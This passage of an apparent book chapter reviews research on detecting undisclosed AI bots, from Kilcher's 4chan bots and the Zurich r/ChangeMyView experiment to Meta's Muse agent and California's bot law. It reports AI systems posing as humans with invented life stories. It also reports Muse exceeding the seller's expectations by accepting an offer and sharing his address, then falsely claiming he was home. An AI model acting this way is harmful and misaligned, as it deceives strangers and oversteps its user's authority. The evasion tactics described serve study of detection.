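In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI, trained a language model on posts from /pol/, a board on the website 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories, and let it post there. People on /pol/ write anonymously, so readers usually can't tell whether two posts come from the same person. But the board shows a flag for the country each poster seems to be in, and Kilcher had routed the bot's connection through the Seychelles. Few other posters can have had that flag, so it probably let readers link the bot's posts and see how much one "person" was writing.

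According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, the posts were so frequent that users soon concluded a bot was responsible. The biggest clue, according to The Next Web, was the bot's blank replies. Real users also post replies without text, but they usually attach an image, which the bot could not do.

Some users thought the posts came from undercover government officials instead. *Automated Trolling*, an academic account of the episode, explains that people on /pol/ regard federal agents as a constant threat. A team of agents sharing one connection would have explained the number of posts about as well as a program, but not the blank posts. Users of /pol/ were far more suspicious than the man in Iowa who argued with MGonz, but some of them first suspected the wrong culprit.

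Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours, by which time many users had recognised it. He had also used nine other bots, and said most users never realised this. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports that the ten bots wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which Kilcher said was more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. Recognising the conspicuous bot had told users little about the other nine, which the public knows about only because Kilcher announced them.

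AI ethicists called the project irresponsible human experimentation, according to Fortune (2022). Within three years a university research team faced much the same accusation.

### The University of Zurich on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million. Members post an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), used deltas to measure how persuasive the models were.

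Software first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

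For each post, the software produced 16 possible replies. Another language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. An account then posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours, which avoided the implausible speed that had drawn attention to thegentlemetre.

A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content. The accounts are a borderline case of undisclosed bots because a person could block a comment. But software wrote and selected each comment, and the abstract describes the reviewer as a safeguard rather than an author.

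The accounts wrote 1,783 comments, according to the count made public after the experiment. According to the abstract, they commented on 1,061 posts, so they must have commented more than once on some. The researchers excluded posts that were no longer on the site, which reduced the sample to 478.

| Condition | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
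| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The AI comments earned deltas three to almost seven times as often as human ones. Guessing the author's characteristics made no clear difference, which agrees with Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' finding that adapting arguments to the individual adds very little. The model with extra training on the community's successful comments did worse than the others. The abstract gives no reason for this, but the comments evidently didn't persuade people by sounding like a member.

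### What the deltas leave unexplained

The gap is too large for the missing posts to explain. Even if the AI had failed on every post the researchers left out, roughly 6.6% of all 1,061 posts would still have produced a delta, assuming the three groups were about equal in size. That is more than twice the human rate.

But the human rate is a low standard. It covers everybody who replied directly to a post, including people who dashed off a sentence, whereas each AI comment was chosen over 15 alternatives. The researchers therefore also compared the AI with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised condition did better than 99% of these members, and better than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. This comparison is much stronger evidence that the AI was good at winning deltas.

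But these people chose which posts to answer, while the software answered posts that passed its filter. Members may pick subjects they care about rather than posts whose writers seem persuadable. The researchers checked one likely source of bias, the advantage of replying early, and report that the results held up. A fairer test would have randomly assigned posts to either skilled human commenters or the AI.

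A delta is also a coarse measure. A post's author may award one for a small concession or for an entirely new opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked a month later whether changes in opinion had lasted, but nobody did this for the deltas.

None of the AI comments in the r/ChangeMyView experiment were labelled as AI-written, so the results can't show whether hiding their origin made them more persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels made no clear difference to how persuasive policy messages were, but labels might matter more on r/ChangeMyView, where some AI comments relied on personal experiences that no machine could have had.

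### Why silence is weak evidence

According to the abstract, members "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the accounts' comments. The researchers took this as confirmation that people find AI-written text hard to recognise, and as a hint that networks of AI bots could blend into online communities.

The lack of accusations shows that the bots could operate for months without a public scandal. It doesn't give a hit rate, because nobody asked members what they thought. Someone who suspected an account could scroll past it. The community's rules also discourage public accusations of bad faith, and members are supposed to contact the moderators instead. Researchers watching the replies to their own comments would have missed most such doubts.

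Members also had little evidence to judge by. If all 34 accounts had contributed equally, each would have written about 52 comments in four months, or roughly one every two days. Thegentlemetre had written more than that in an hour. A person reading one comment could not notice repetition across the accounts or see the 15 rejected drafts.

Reddit's automatic filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts, but not necessarily by recognising the writing. Filters can also react to new accounts or shared internet addresses, as Twitter's may have done with the bots that Freitas and colleagues released. One can't calculate a d′ for Reddit's filters either without knowing how many real people they wrongly caught. The other 13 accounts survived, and even if they had written every comment, each would have averaged only a little more than one a day.

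### Invented lives and the moderators' complaint

The researchers told the moderators of r/ChangeMyView about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the community in April. The moderators objected that the forum did not allow undisclosed AI comments, that nobody had asked their permission, and that members had not agreed to take part. They also published examples of what the accounts had claimed about themselves. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a counsellor for abuse victims, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

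These claims reflect badly on the human review, because if a researcher did read every comment, then someone read these and let them through. The false claims also complicate the results, because a post's author might give a delta out of respect for a painful experience. The comment would then have succeeded partly through false testimony, which an honest human commenter could not have used.

The researchers replied that the university's ethics committee had approved the study and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the community's rules. They also argued that people who knew about the AI would not have behaved naturally. After the complaints and Reddit's threat of legal action, they decided not to publish the full paper.

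Their argument about natural behaviour is partly right, because researchers can't observe how unwarned people behave if they warn them first. But people can agree to be in a study without being warned about the deception. The volunteers whom Gressel and colleagues deceived for a week knew they were taking part in research, and learned the truth at the end. Recruiting people this way would have made the Zurich study less realistic, but the researchers could then have asked participants whether they suspected anything instead of guessing from their silence.

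### Suspicion in a group with no AI

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 221 marketing students at a US university discussed Thanksgiving memories in an online forum in November 2026. The students were split among nine discussions lasting four days. Three discussions had only human participants. Each of the other six included four AI agents, either generic or with personas based on the writing styles of real Reddit users. After every two human comments, one agent had a chance to reply. Everyone had an invented name, and nothing marked the agents' comments as AI.

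The consent form warned all the students that AI agents might take part, but nobody told them which participants, if any, were AI. Afterwards they said whether they thought anyone in their discussion was an AI.

| Discussion | Students who thought an AI was present |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 61% |
| With generic AI agents | 66% |
| With AI agents that had personas | 64% |

If "yes" counts as a hit in the discussions with AI and as a false alarm in the others, d′ is about 0.1. The sample was too small to prove that the students were guessing, because discussions with and without AI could plausibly differ by as much as 18 points. But the warning clearly caused a lot of suspicion in discussions without AI.

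Each discussion had about 25 participants, and a student who doubted only one of them would have answered "yes", so the 61% figure doesn't mean that students distrusted most of the people they met. For the same reason, this question is easier to get wrong in a human-only group than a question about a single partner.

Students could hardly tell whether agents were present, but the agents still changed the conversations. In the human-only discussions, 63% of the students who posted got no reply. That fell to 27% with generic agents and 21% with personas. A reply within five minutes usually led the student to post again, whereas later replies often arrived after the student had left. No student in the human-only groups got a reply that quickly. Fast replies had made thegentlemetre look suspicious, but here they kept people talking, perhaps because the agents' comments were short and the setting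 was chatty.

The students' comments also became more varied, with more about games, films and other holidays. Generic agents asked questions in 68% of their comments and rarely used words like "I" or "my", while agents with personas used such words in 94% of theirs and shared made-up personal experiences. Students were about equally likely to suspect an AI with either type, so the made-up experiences did not noticeably help or hurt the disguise.

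### Teammates who encouraged or objected

The students discussing Thanksgiving had no correct answer to reach and could leave whenever they liked. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a study in which 905 participants worked on a task in groups of three, where one or two members might be AI agents. The researchers told participants only that the study was about online collaboration.

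Each team had ten minutes of text chat to rank items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the snow, debate whom a self-driving car should save, or invent a film plot. The members appeared as Kevin, Stuart and Bob. An agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of writing something each time. It used casual phrases, made occasional mistakes, and could not send more than three messages in a row. Some agents had a supportive persona that praised ideas and sought agreement, and others had a contrarian one that questioned and disagreed.

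Afterwards, as in the later study by Yan, Jin and colleagues, participants marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They marked 30.8% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones. If "not sure" is counted as a failure to say "AI", d′ is about 0.1, so most of the correct answers could have been guesses.

The personas still affected the teams. A contrarian agent working with two people lowered their "psychological safety" (how safe they felt speaking up or admitting mistakes) by about 0.7 standard deviations. Two independent raters who did not know which teams included AI judged these teams' discussions about 0.9 standard deviations worse than those of all-human teams. A supportive agent improved discussions by about 0.6 standard deviations but did not clearly make people feel safer.

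In the snow survival task, people who had worked with another person and a contrarian agent improved their own rankings more than people from all-human teams. Being contradicted may have been unpleasant but useful for a problem with a right answer. Contrarian agents brought no such benefit in the other two tasks.

Yan and colleagues call the combination of strong effects and poor detection a "social blindspot", and report that the main effects remained after they adjusted for each person's detection score. The adjustment is not very informative, because each score rested on guesses about only two teammates and overall accuracy was close to chance. A high score therefore mostly reflected luck and could not reliably separate people who knew from people who did not. The experiment also did not include announced AI teammates or human teammates told to object to everything, and a disagreeable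 person might have lowered safety just as much. The results show that an undetected agent can change how a team works, but not that the effect depends on the agent being undetected or being AI.

### Faces and voices on video calls

Adding a face made detection much easier. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 paid participants each had a video call of about ten minutes with an AI agent that combined a language model with a synthetic voice and a moving, lifelike face. The researchers did not warn participants that they would be talking to an AI, and told the agents to present themselves as human. Depending on the call, the agent chatted, interviewed the participant for a teaching job, planned a party or made up a story with them.

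When asked how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI, participants answered as follows.

| Time to realise | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 80.5% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 13.0% |
| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | 2.5% |
| Over 5 minutes | 3.0% |
| Never realised | 1.0% |

Only two of the 200 people said they had never noticed that the caller was an AI. But the researchers had told them so before asking. Admitting to having missed it could be embarrassing, and people are poor judges of what they knew ten minutes earlier. One participant who chose "over 5 minutes" also described cues that had given the agent away "from the very beginning". That person may have noticed strange mouth movements at once and drawn the conclusion later, or may have remembered them as strange only after learning that the caller was an AI.

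The experiment didn't include calls with real people, so it couldn't measure a false-alarm rate. Real people's faces also freeze on video calls, and their answers can be delayed. One of the two participants who never noticed had blamed early glitches on the call.

Most participants probably weren't fooled. They most often mentioned unnatural movement, an odd voice and strange facial expressions. The agents took an average of 3.8 seconds to answer, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary conversation. Participants rated the picture as the least realistic part and gave the words the largest share of top marks for realism.

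Software, unlike people, did better with the words than with the video. The best detector of AI-written text had an error rate of 8% on transcripts from one supplier's agents and 23% on transcripts from the other's. The best video detector was wrong about a third of the time. People seem to have caught these agents by their faces and voices, and mostly did not mention the signs in the words that a program could use. As the faces improve, callers will lose the cues that helped them most. The agents in the study used models such as GPT-4o and a small version of GPT-5.4, and Barrington and colleagues expect realism to keep improving quickly.

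### A keyboard for sale in Toronto

In most of these cases, the bot's operator intended it to pass as a person. In late September 2026, an AI assistant passed as a person on behalf of a man who wanted to avoid haggling.

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, was selling a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, handle his listings for a day (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). Muse can act in a user's apps without waiting for a prompt each time, unlike an ordinary chatbot.

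A buyer called Usman asked whether the keyboard, listed at 15 Canadian dollars, was available and at once got the reply "Yep still available!" The website Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that Muse accepted his offer of 10 dollars and sent him Robb's address. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter at about 9:15 that evening and wrote that he was outside. At 9:27 Robb's account answered, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was not at home and did not know that Usman existed. Nobody came down, and Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating. Muse later apologised from Robb's account, saying that Robb had "got tied up".

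According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays a Guardian investigation, Usman believed throughout that he was speaking to Robb. The truth again came from outside the conversation, when Robb wrote to him personally a day later. Like the vice president at BBN in the 1960s, Usman had clear evidence that something was wrong and blamed the person he thought was typing. When a seller says he is at home but doesn't open the door, rudeness is a plausible explanation, because people who sell things online are often unreliable.

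Robb and Meta disagree about what he had authorised. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, told Muse to keep its messages "short, casual, and human", and selected "Allow Always" when it asked for permission to run the listing. He says he expected it to check with him before accepting an offer. David Singleton of the Muse team said that in earlier reports of this kind, Muse had turned out to have followed instructions and asked correctly (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Robb replied that it had not asked him about this sale until the buyer was already there.

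In a message to Robb, Muse blamed an "auto-reply" for the claim that he was at home. That is not good evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to what caused it. The instruction to sound human may have contributed, since a seller would normally answer "Yep I'm here!" But that instruction was about tone, and nothing in Robb's reported messages told Muse to invent his whereabouts.

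The dispute over permission matters more to Robb than to Usman, who had agreed to nothing and would have been just as misled if Robb had approved every message. This is only one case, and it became public because Robb reviews technology for a living and the deal went wrong. If he had been at home and brought the keyboard downstairs, Usman would probably never have learned that a program had arranged the sale.

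Such cases could become common even if nobody sets out to deceive. The Guardian reported that people had downloaded Muse three million times by the end of September, and OpenAI has since released a rival. These cases are also harder to spot than most earlier ones. Fake dating profiles use someone else's photos, and the Zurich accounts posed as invented people. Robb's account belonged to a real person with an address and a keyboard for sale, so checking that its owner was real would not have helped Usman.

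## The cues people rely on and the cues that work

Most people who met undisclosed language models in forums and group chats seem not to have noticed them. The messages may have contained nothing that distinguished the models from people, or people may have overlooked the differences. Judges would score near zero in either case, so a low score can't show which is right. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate the two explanations by measuring how much information a text contains about whether a machine wrote it, and then how much of that information readers use. The same approach can test whether any single cue differs between machines and humans, and whether people rely on it.

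### Verdicts on 1,572 teammates

The 2026 study by Yan and colleagues provides evidence on both which cues people rely on and which cues work. It probably analyses the same experiment as the 2025 paper by Yan and colleagues on undisclosed AI teammates, since both report 905 participants and nearly identical rates. After exclusions, the 2026 study kept 786 people, who had chatted in groups of three and each judged their two teammates, giving 1,572 verdicts.

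| Teammate | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

The hit rate is 217/685, or 31.7%, and the false-alarm rate is 245/887, or 27.6%. This gives

d′ = z(217/685) − z(245/887) ≈ −0.477 − (−0.594) ≈ 0.117

In these rates, "not sure" counts as not answering "AI". According to the paper's supplement, the calculation excludes "not sure" answers, but the published rates include them in the totals. Excluding them hardly changes d′, which becomes about 0.125, with a hit rate of 217/575 (37.7%) and a false-alarm rate of 245/740 (33.1%).

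The 95% confidence interval for the published d′ runs from −0.007 to 0.257, which includes zero but also allows for a slight ability to tell humans from machines. At the upper end, an unbiased judge who met equal numbers of each would be right about 55% of the time. In the mixed groups of two humans and one AI, d′ was 0.017 when the AI was contrarian and −0.068 when it was supportive.

Participants rated how human each teammate seemed on a seven-point scale, giving AI agents an average of 5.10 and humans 5.40. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about 0.18 standard deviations, and 5.10 is still well towards the human end of the scale.

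### What a classifier found in the same chats

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the chats contained enough information to do better. They took ten measurements of each teammate's messages, such as average reply time, variety of vocabulary and how positive the wording was. They trained a classifier on some groups to combine these measurements into a score, then tested it on the others.

The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.983. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen AI teammate a higher score than a randomly chosen human teammate, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. This equals the share of correct choices the classifier would make if it had to pick the AI from each such pair, and the formula for two-way choices converts 0.983 to a d′ of about 3.0. The participants' d′ of 0.117 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.53.

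The researchers also had the classifier pick the member most likely to be an AI in each of 149 mixed groups. It was right in 95.3% of them, compared with the third expected from guessing. It did just as well without reply times (96.6%). The agents therefore did not write exactly like people, and the participants must have failed for some other reason.

The comparison favours the classifier. It was trained on hundreds of teammates labelled as human or AI, and in the mixed groups it had to choose exactly one AI. The participants had no examples, and most had probably not thought about AI until the questionnaire. The testing procedure may also have slightly inflated the classifier's score. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUC averaged 0.585 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. That is a reason not to treat the reported 0.983 as exact, but it can't explain most of the gap.

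### The cues in the group chats

The mismatch becomes clearer when one compares what influenced the participants with what marked the AI.

| Cue | Effect on participants' verdicts | What it indicated in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Slow replies | Made a teammate seem human | Nothing clear |
| Conversational style | Made a teammate seem human | An AI, strongly |
| Few function words, such as "the" and "of" | No clear effect | An AI |
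| Positive tone | No clear effect | An AI |
| Varied vocabulary | No clear effect | An AI, less strongly |

Conversational style is the most striking case. When a teammate's style was one standard deviation more conversational than average, the odds of a participant calling them an AI were about 21% lower, but the odds that they were an AI were almost eleven times as high. The confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from about three to 36 times.

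The odds of participants accusing a teammate were also about 19% lower if the teammate's replies were one standard deviation slower. But in the full sample, slower replies were a sign of an AI. That sample included groups with one human and two AI agents, where the whole conversation may have been slower because only one person was typing. In the mixed groups, reply speed did not clearly distinguish the AI from the humans.

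The participants' written explanations show the same reliance on speed. "Fast" was the most distinctive word in their explanations both when they correctly identified an AI and when they wrongly accused a human. When they mistook an AI for a person, they were unusually likely to mention slang or emotions. "Disagree" was also distinctive in correct accusations, yet participants caught 28% of contrarian agents and 27% of supportive ones in the mixed groups. People may have other reasons to suspect that someone who disagrees with them is a bot. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* points out that calling an account a bot is also a way to dismiss its political views.

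Most of the participants probably judged by an overall impression, with no particular cue in mind. About 60% of their explanations were general remarks about a teammate seeming human or giving good answers, and all ten measurements together barely predicted their verdicts (an AUC of 0.527). The participants also did not follow a bad rule consistently. If everyone had treated a conversational style as proof of a human, d′ would have been clearly negative, as it was for judges who met GPT-4.5 with a persona.

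People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were not clearly better at detection (the correlation was 0.075 among the 349 people with scores). Personality, age and education were not clearly related to detection either. This is only weak evidence that AI literacy doesn't help, because each person's detection score was based on only two verdicts.

### How far the classifier's cues would travel

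All the agents had the same instructions apart from their supportive or contrarian persona. They had to use casual language in at least 90% of their messages, make small mistakes in about 30%, and write no more than 20 words at a time. People discussing how to survive a plane crash evidently wrote less casually than that. The classifier may have learned to recognise agents that took the instructions too far. An operator could weaken that cue by changing a sentence of the prompt.

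Yan and colleagues did not test the classifier on another agent design, over a longer acquaintance or outside their own three tasks. Its score shows that these agents differed from these people in a ten-minute text chat. It does not measure how accurate a detector would be on a forum.

Positive tone may be a more general cue, since Chakraborty and colleagues found it with different agents in their discussions of Thanksgiving. The AI comments were more positive and less toxic than the students' comments. Giving the agents personas brought the length of their comments and their use of words like "I" close to the human level, but the difference in tone remained. Agents that joined after more human comments were only slightly closer to the students' tone. Still, the difference is only an average, so tone can't reliably show whether a particular commenter is a bot.

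### Flawed rules for judging profiles

People reading a profile can't question its writer, but they can study the text for as long as they like. For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) had 4,600 people judge whether 7,600 self-descriptions, of the kind found on job, dating and Airbnb host profiles, were written by real people or by language models of the time. Readers were right 50% to 52% of the time in the three main experiments. Paying them for accuracy did not help much (51.6%), and neither did telling them after each answer whether they had been right (51.2%).

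The readers agreed slightly more often than they would have by chance, which suggested that they shared some mistaken rules. Jakesch and colleagues compared features of the profiles with the readers' verdicts and with the profiles' actual origins.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to mean | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
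| Grammatical problems | AI | Human |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | AI | Human |
| Family topics or first-person words | Human | Neither |

A separate group of readers marked nonsensical or repetitive profiles without having to say who wrote them. A rule that labeled a profile AI-written if at least a third of these readers had marked it was right 58.8% of the time. People could therefore notice useful signs when asked about them, but they lost the benefit when judging who wrote a profile because they also relied on misleading signs.

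Bad rules explain only part of readers' failure, because even better rules would not have made them good detectors. The signs people could see in a short profile were weak, allowing only 58.8% accuracy, whereas the classifier in the group chats had strong ones.

A bot's maker can also exploit the mistakes readers share. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would think were human, then used it to choose among AI-written ones. New readers judged the chosen profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people. This may also help explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the person it competed with, because a persona can match people's idea of human writing better than a real person does.

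### Readers who recognised almost every AI article

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report a very different result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid nine freelancers to judge whether a person or a language model had written articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and Smithsonian Magazine, and a language model wrote the other half with the same titles and similar lengths.

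On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use language models for writing identified 56.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI. Their d′ was about 0.1, similar to that of Yan and colleagues' participants. Five people who often used language models for writing or editing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. These five then judged another 240 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the full 300.

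Both groups noticed vocabulary, but the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine and expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the AI text was actually more grammatical. They rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, close to the experienced readers' 4.39.

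The experts looked for different things. One judged whether quotations sounded like real speech, and another judged whether the details served a purpose. Only one noticed that the models often reused the same names for invented people, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. Because the experts relied on different cues, their majority vote was more reliable than most of them were individually.

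These readers had several advantages over people in a chat. An article contains far more text than a few 20-word messages, and most of the models wrote in their usual style, without a persona. The readers also knew that AI had written some of the articles and had to justify each verdict in a paragraph. But the inexperienced readers had the same advantages and still scored near chance, so experience must have mattered. The researchers chose the first expert for a high score, then recruited four others for their similar backgrounds. All four did well, which is better evidence than picking the five best scorers from a crowd, though the sample is still only five people.

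### What kind of experience helps

Ordinary chatbot use does not seem to be enough to make people good at detecting bots. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between chatbot use and accuracy in their live tests. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Chein and colleagues in which people who were better at solving unfamiliar problems were also better at detecting AI text, while time spent on smartphones and social media was not linked to better detection. However, *Human or Machine?* reports that the listeners most familiar with AI correctly judged 78.8% of spoken dialogues, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. The speech systems in that test were easier to recognise than good text models, so experienced listeners may have had more cues to notice.

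Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't reliably help people detect AI text either. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists studies in which spine surgeons could not pick out AI-written application statements and licensed clinicians could not pick out AI-written advice. In another study, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, however, found that experts in medicine and in the humanities could both identify ChatGPT's essays, largely by their style, which didn't require medical knowledge.

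A likely explanation for Russell and colleagues' result is that people who edit AI drafts read a lot of text they know came from a machine and have to decide what is wrong with it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe also knows a machine wrote it but has no reason to study the prose, and someone who scrolls past AI text on social media may never learn what it was. Editing would therefore work as training with the correct answers supplied. Russell and colleagues did not test this explanation, but experiments on feedback make it plausible.

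### Learning from immediate feedback

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of roughly 100-word passages. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by its human author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants had to pick the human passage, and a randomly selected half were told after each choice whether they were right.

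The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time (d′ of about 0.55), and the group without it 55.4% (d′ of about 0.2). Only the feedback group became more accurate as it worked through the pairs. The researchers had not explained any cues, so participants must have found them for themselves.

Feedback also corrected people's confidence. Without it, participants did worst when they were most confident, scoring below chance. One reason was that they believed the more readable passage must be the human one. They were far more likely to be right when they found the human passage easier to read. The feedback group also made this mistake, but less often.

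*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the journal version of the study, concludes that how often people used AI made a negligible difference. Giving seventeen answers and having them corrected made a larger one.

Feedback did not help the readers in Jakesch and colleagues' study. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which training raised accuracy in judging GPT-3's writing to only about 55%. Milička and colleagues' participants had the easier task of comparing two passages, while Jakesch's readers saw one profile at a time. The profiles also contained few reliable cues, and feedback can teach people to use a cue only if they can see it in the text.

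Even a skilled reader may not stay accurate for long. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that accuracy at judging news articles fell after about 30 items, as people increasingly called everything fake. The 1,054 participants averaged just over two judgments each, so this finding must rest on the small minority who judged many more. A moderator on a busy forum would pass 30 items quickly.

### Asking what the bot cannot see

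All these readers judged finished texts. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested learning in live conversation, through a game for middle-school pupils at a US summer camp. Three pupils chatted anonymously with three bots, each imitating one of the pupils, and then everybody voted on whom to remove. The pupils sat in one room but could communicate only through the chat.

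Pupils voted correctly for a bot 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second, even though the researchers had given the bots more information about each pupil's slang and interests before the second day. With so few pupils, the rise could be chance (p = 0.10), though an analysis of 215 individual votes supported it more strongly. The percentages are also less impressive than they look, because a pupil who voted at random for one of the other five players would pick a bot 60% of the time in the first round, and every pupil could easily recognise the bot claiming to be them.

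The change in tactics is more informative. On the first day, 38% of the messages the researchers analysed were random or chaotic, and 3% tried to exploit gaps in the bots' information. On the second day, random or chaotic messages fell to 9%, and attempts to exploit those gaps rose to 15%. One pupil asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" The same pupil asked how many people were in the chat and found that a bot would answer six, although the pupils knew that only three of the players were human.

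Asking about the colour of the wall works however well a bot writes, because the pupils shared a room that the bots could not see. Jones and Bergen's students could similarly ask each other about lunch spots on campus. The wall question would be useless with a stranger in another city, who wouldn't know the colour either. People who share no surroundings or history have few questions of this kind to ask.

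### When a good rule goes out of date

One of Russell and colleagues' five experts had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, a rule that failed when the model changed. This reader caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three sets, which came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's newer o1-pro used plenty of contractions and slang, and the reader caught only 17% of its articles. That fell to zero when the researchers gave o1-pro a list of the experts' clues and told it to avoid them. The other four experts still caught at least 87% of the articles in both o1-pro sets, so the five experts' majority verdict barely changed.

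Zhao and colleagues measured a similar change in more than 3,800 people. Participants read a short story about something like irony or deception, then saw two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a model. When they had to find the AI's answer, their d′ fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. When they had to find the human's answer, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27. People did better when looking for the AI's answer, even though the two tasks are logically the same.

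A classifier that used features such as length and punctuation could still tell AI answers from human ones, and its accuracy fell only from 98.3% with GPT-4 to 92.5% with GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than human ones, and readers had correctly treated length, the cue they found easiest to use, as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were much closer to human length. The remaining differences were more in punctuation density and the number of typing errors, to which readers paid less attention. GPT-5 used these cues well when it acted as the judge, with a d′ of about 2.

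### Cues from the teletype to the AI agent

Most of the cues in earlier cases stopped working in the same way. Each helped people detect a particular kind of program until a better program or a small precaution by the operator removed it.

| Cue | When it worked | What weakened or removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply speed | In the 1990s, and on AskReddit in 2020, when bots wrote faster than anyone could type | Programmed delays and less frequent posts |
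| Repetition | From the 1960s to the 2000s, against stored phrases; weakly in AI-written profiles around 2022 | Language models that compose each reply afresh |
| Ignored questions | From the 1960s to the 2000s, unless illness or poor English seemed to excuse them | Language models that respond to specific remarks |
| Spelling | In the 2020s, when faultless text could suggest a language model | Instructions to make mistakes |
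| Politeness | In the 2020s, against language models in their usual style | Personas that use slang or rudeness, although a positive tone may remain |
| Account records | From the "bot spot" of the 1990s to mass retweeting in the 2010s and nonstop posting in 2020 | Slow posting from many accounts, and agents that use a real person's account |

Here, a cue "worked" if it could separate bots from people, even if nobody used it successfully. Barry noticed Julia's speed and Lara noticed its repetition well before either of them concluded that Julia was a machine. The questions Ivana ignored were visible to Epstein for months. Until the 2000s, people often had good cues but did not know that they were signs of a bot. Participants in recent experiments know that AI can chat, but many of the cues they associate with it no longer work.

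Spelling is a cue that still works on average but fails in individual cases. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small test with several people and AI agents in each chat, reports that human messages contained spelling mistakes more often than AI ones, though the rate varied between models. Such a difference can help a classifier over thousands of messages, but a mistake in a single message shows very little, because a bot's operator can easily add one.

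Judging by politeness has a further cost, because it counts against polite people, as the results of "Human or Not?" showed.

Account records have stayed useful longer than most cues in the messages, because hiding them has drawbacks for the operator. An account that posts once every two days, as the Zurich accounts did on average, attracts little attention but also reaches few people. Running 34 accounts makes up for this, but they may share an internet connection or act at similar times. But ordinary users rarely see these records, and the companies that hold them don't always want to find bots, as Ashley Madison's customers discovered. The records also help little with an agent like Muse that uses its owner's real account.

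## Disclosure rules and other checks on persuasive AI

Few people can reliably detect a well-written bot, so other protections are needed. Lawmakers can require bot operators to disclose their bots, and developers can train models to disclose that they are machines. Platforms can search for bots in records that users never see. People could also carry a credential proving that they are human. Dishonest operators can evade each of these measures, though some cost much more to evade than others.

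### California's bot law

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The ban applies only when the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. Platforms that host bots have no duty under this law.

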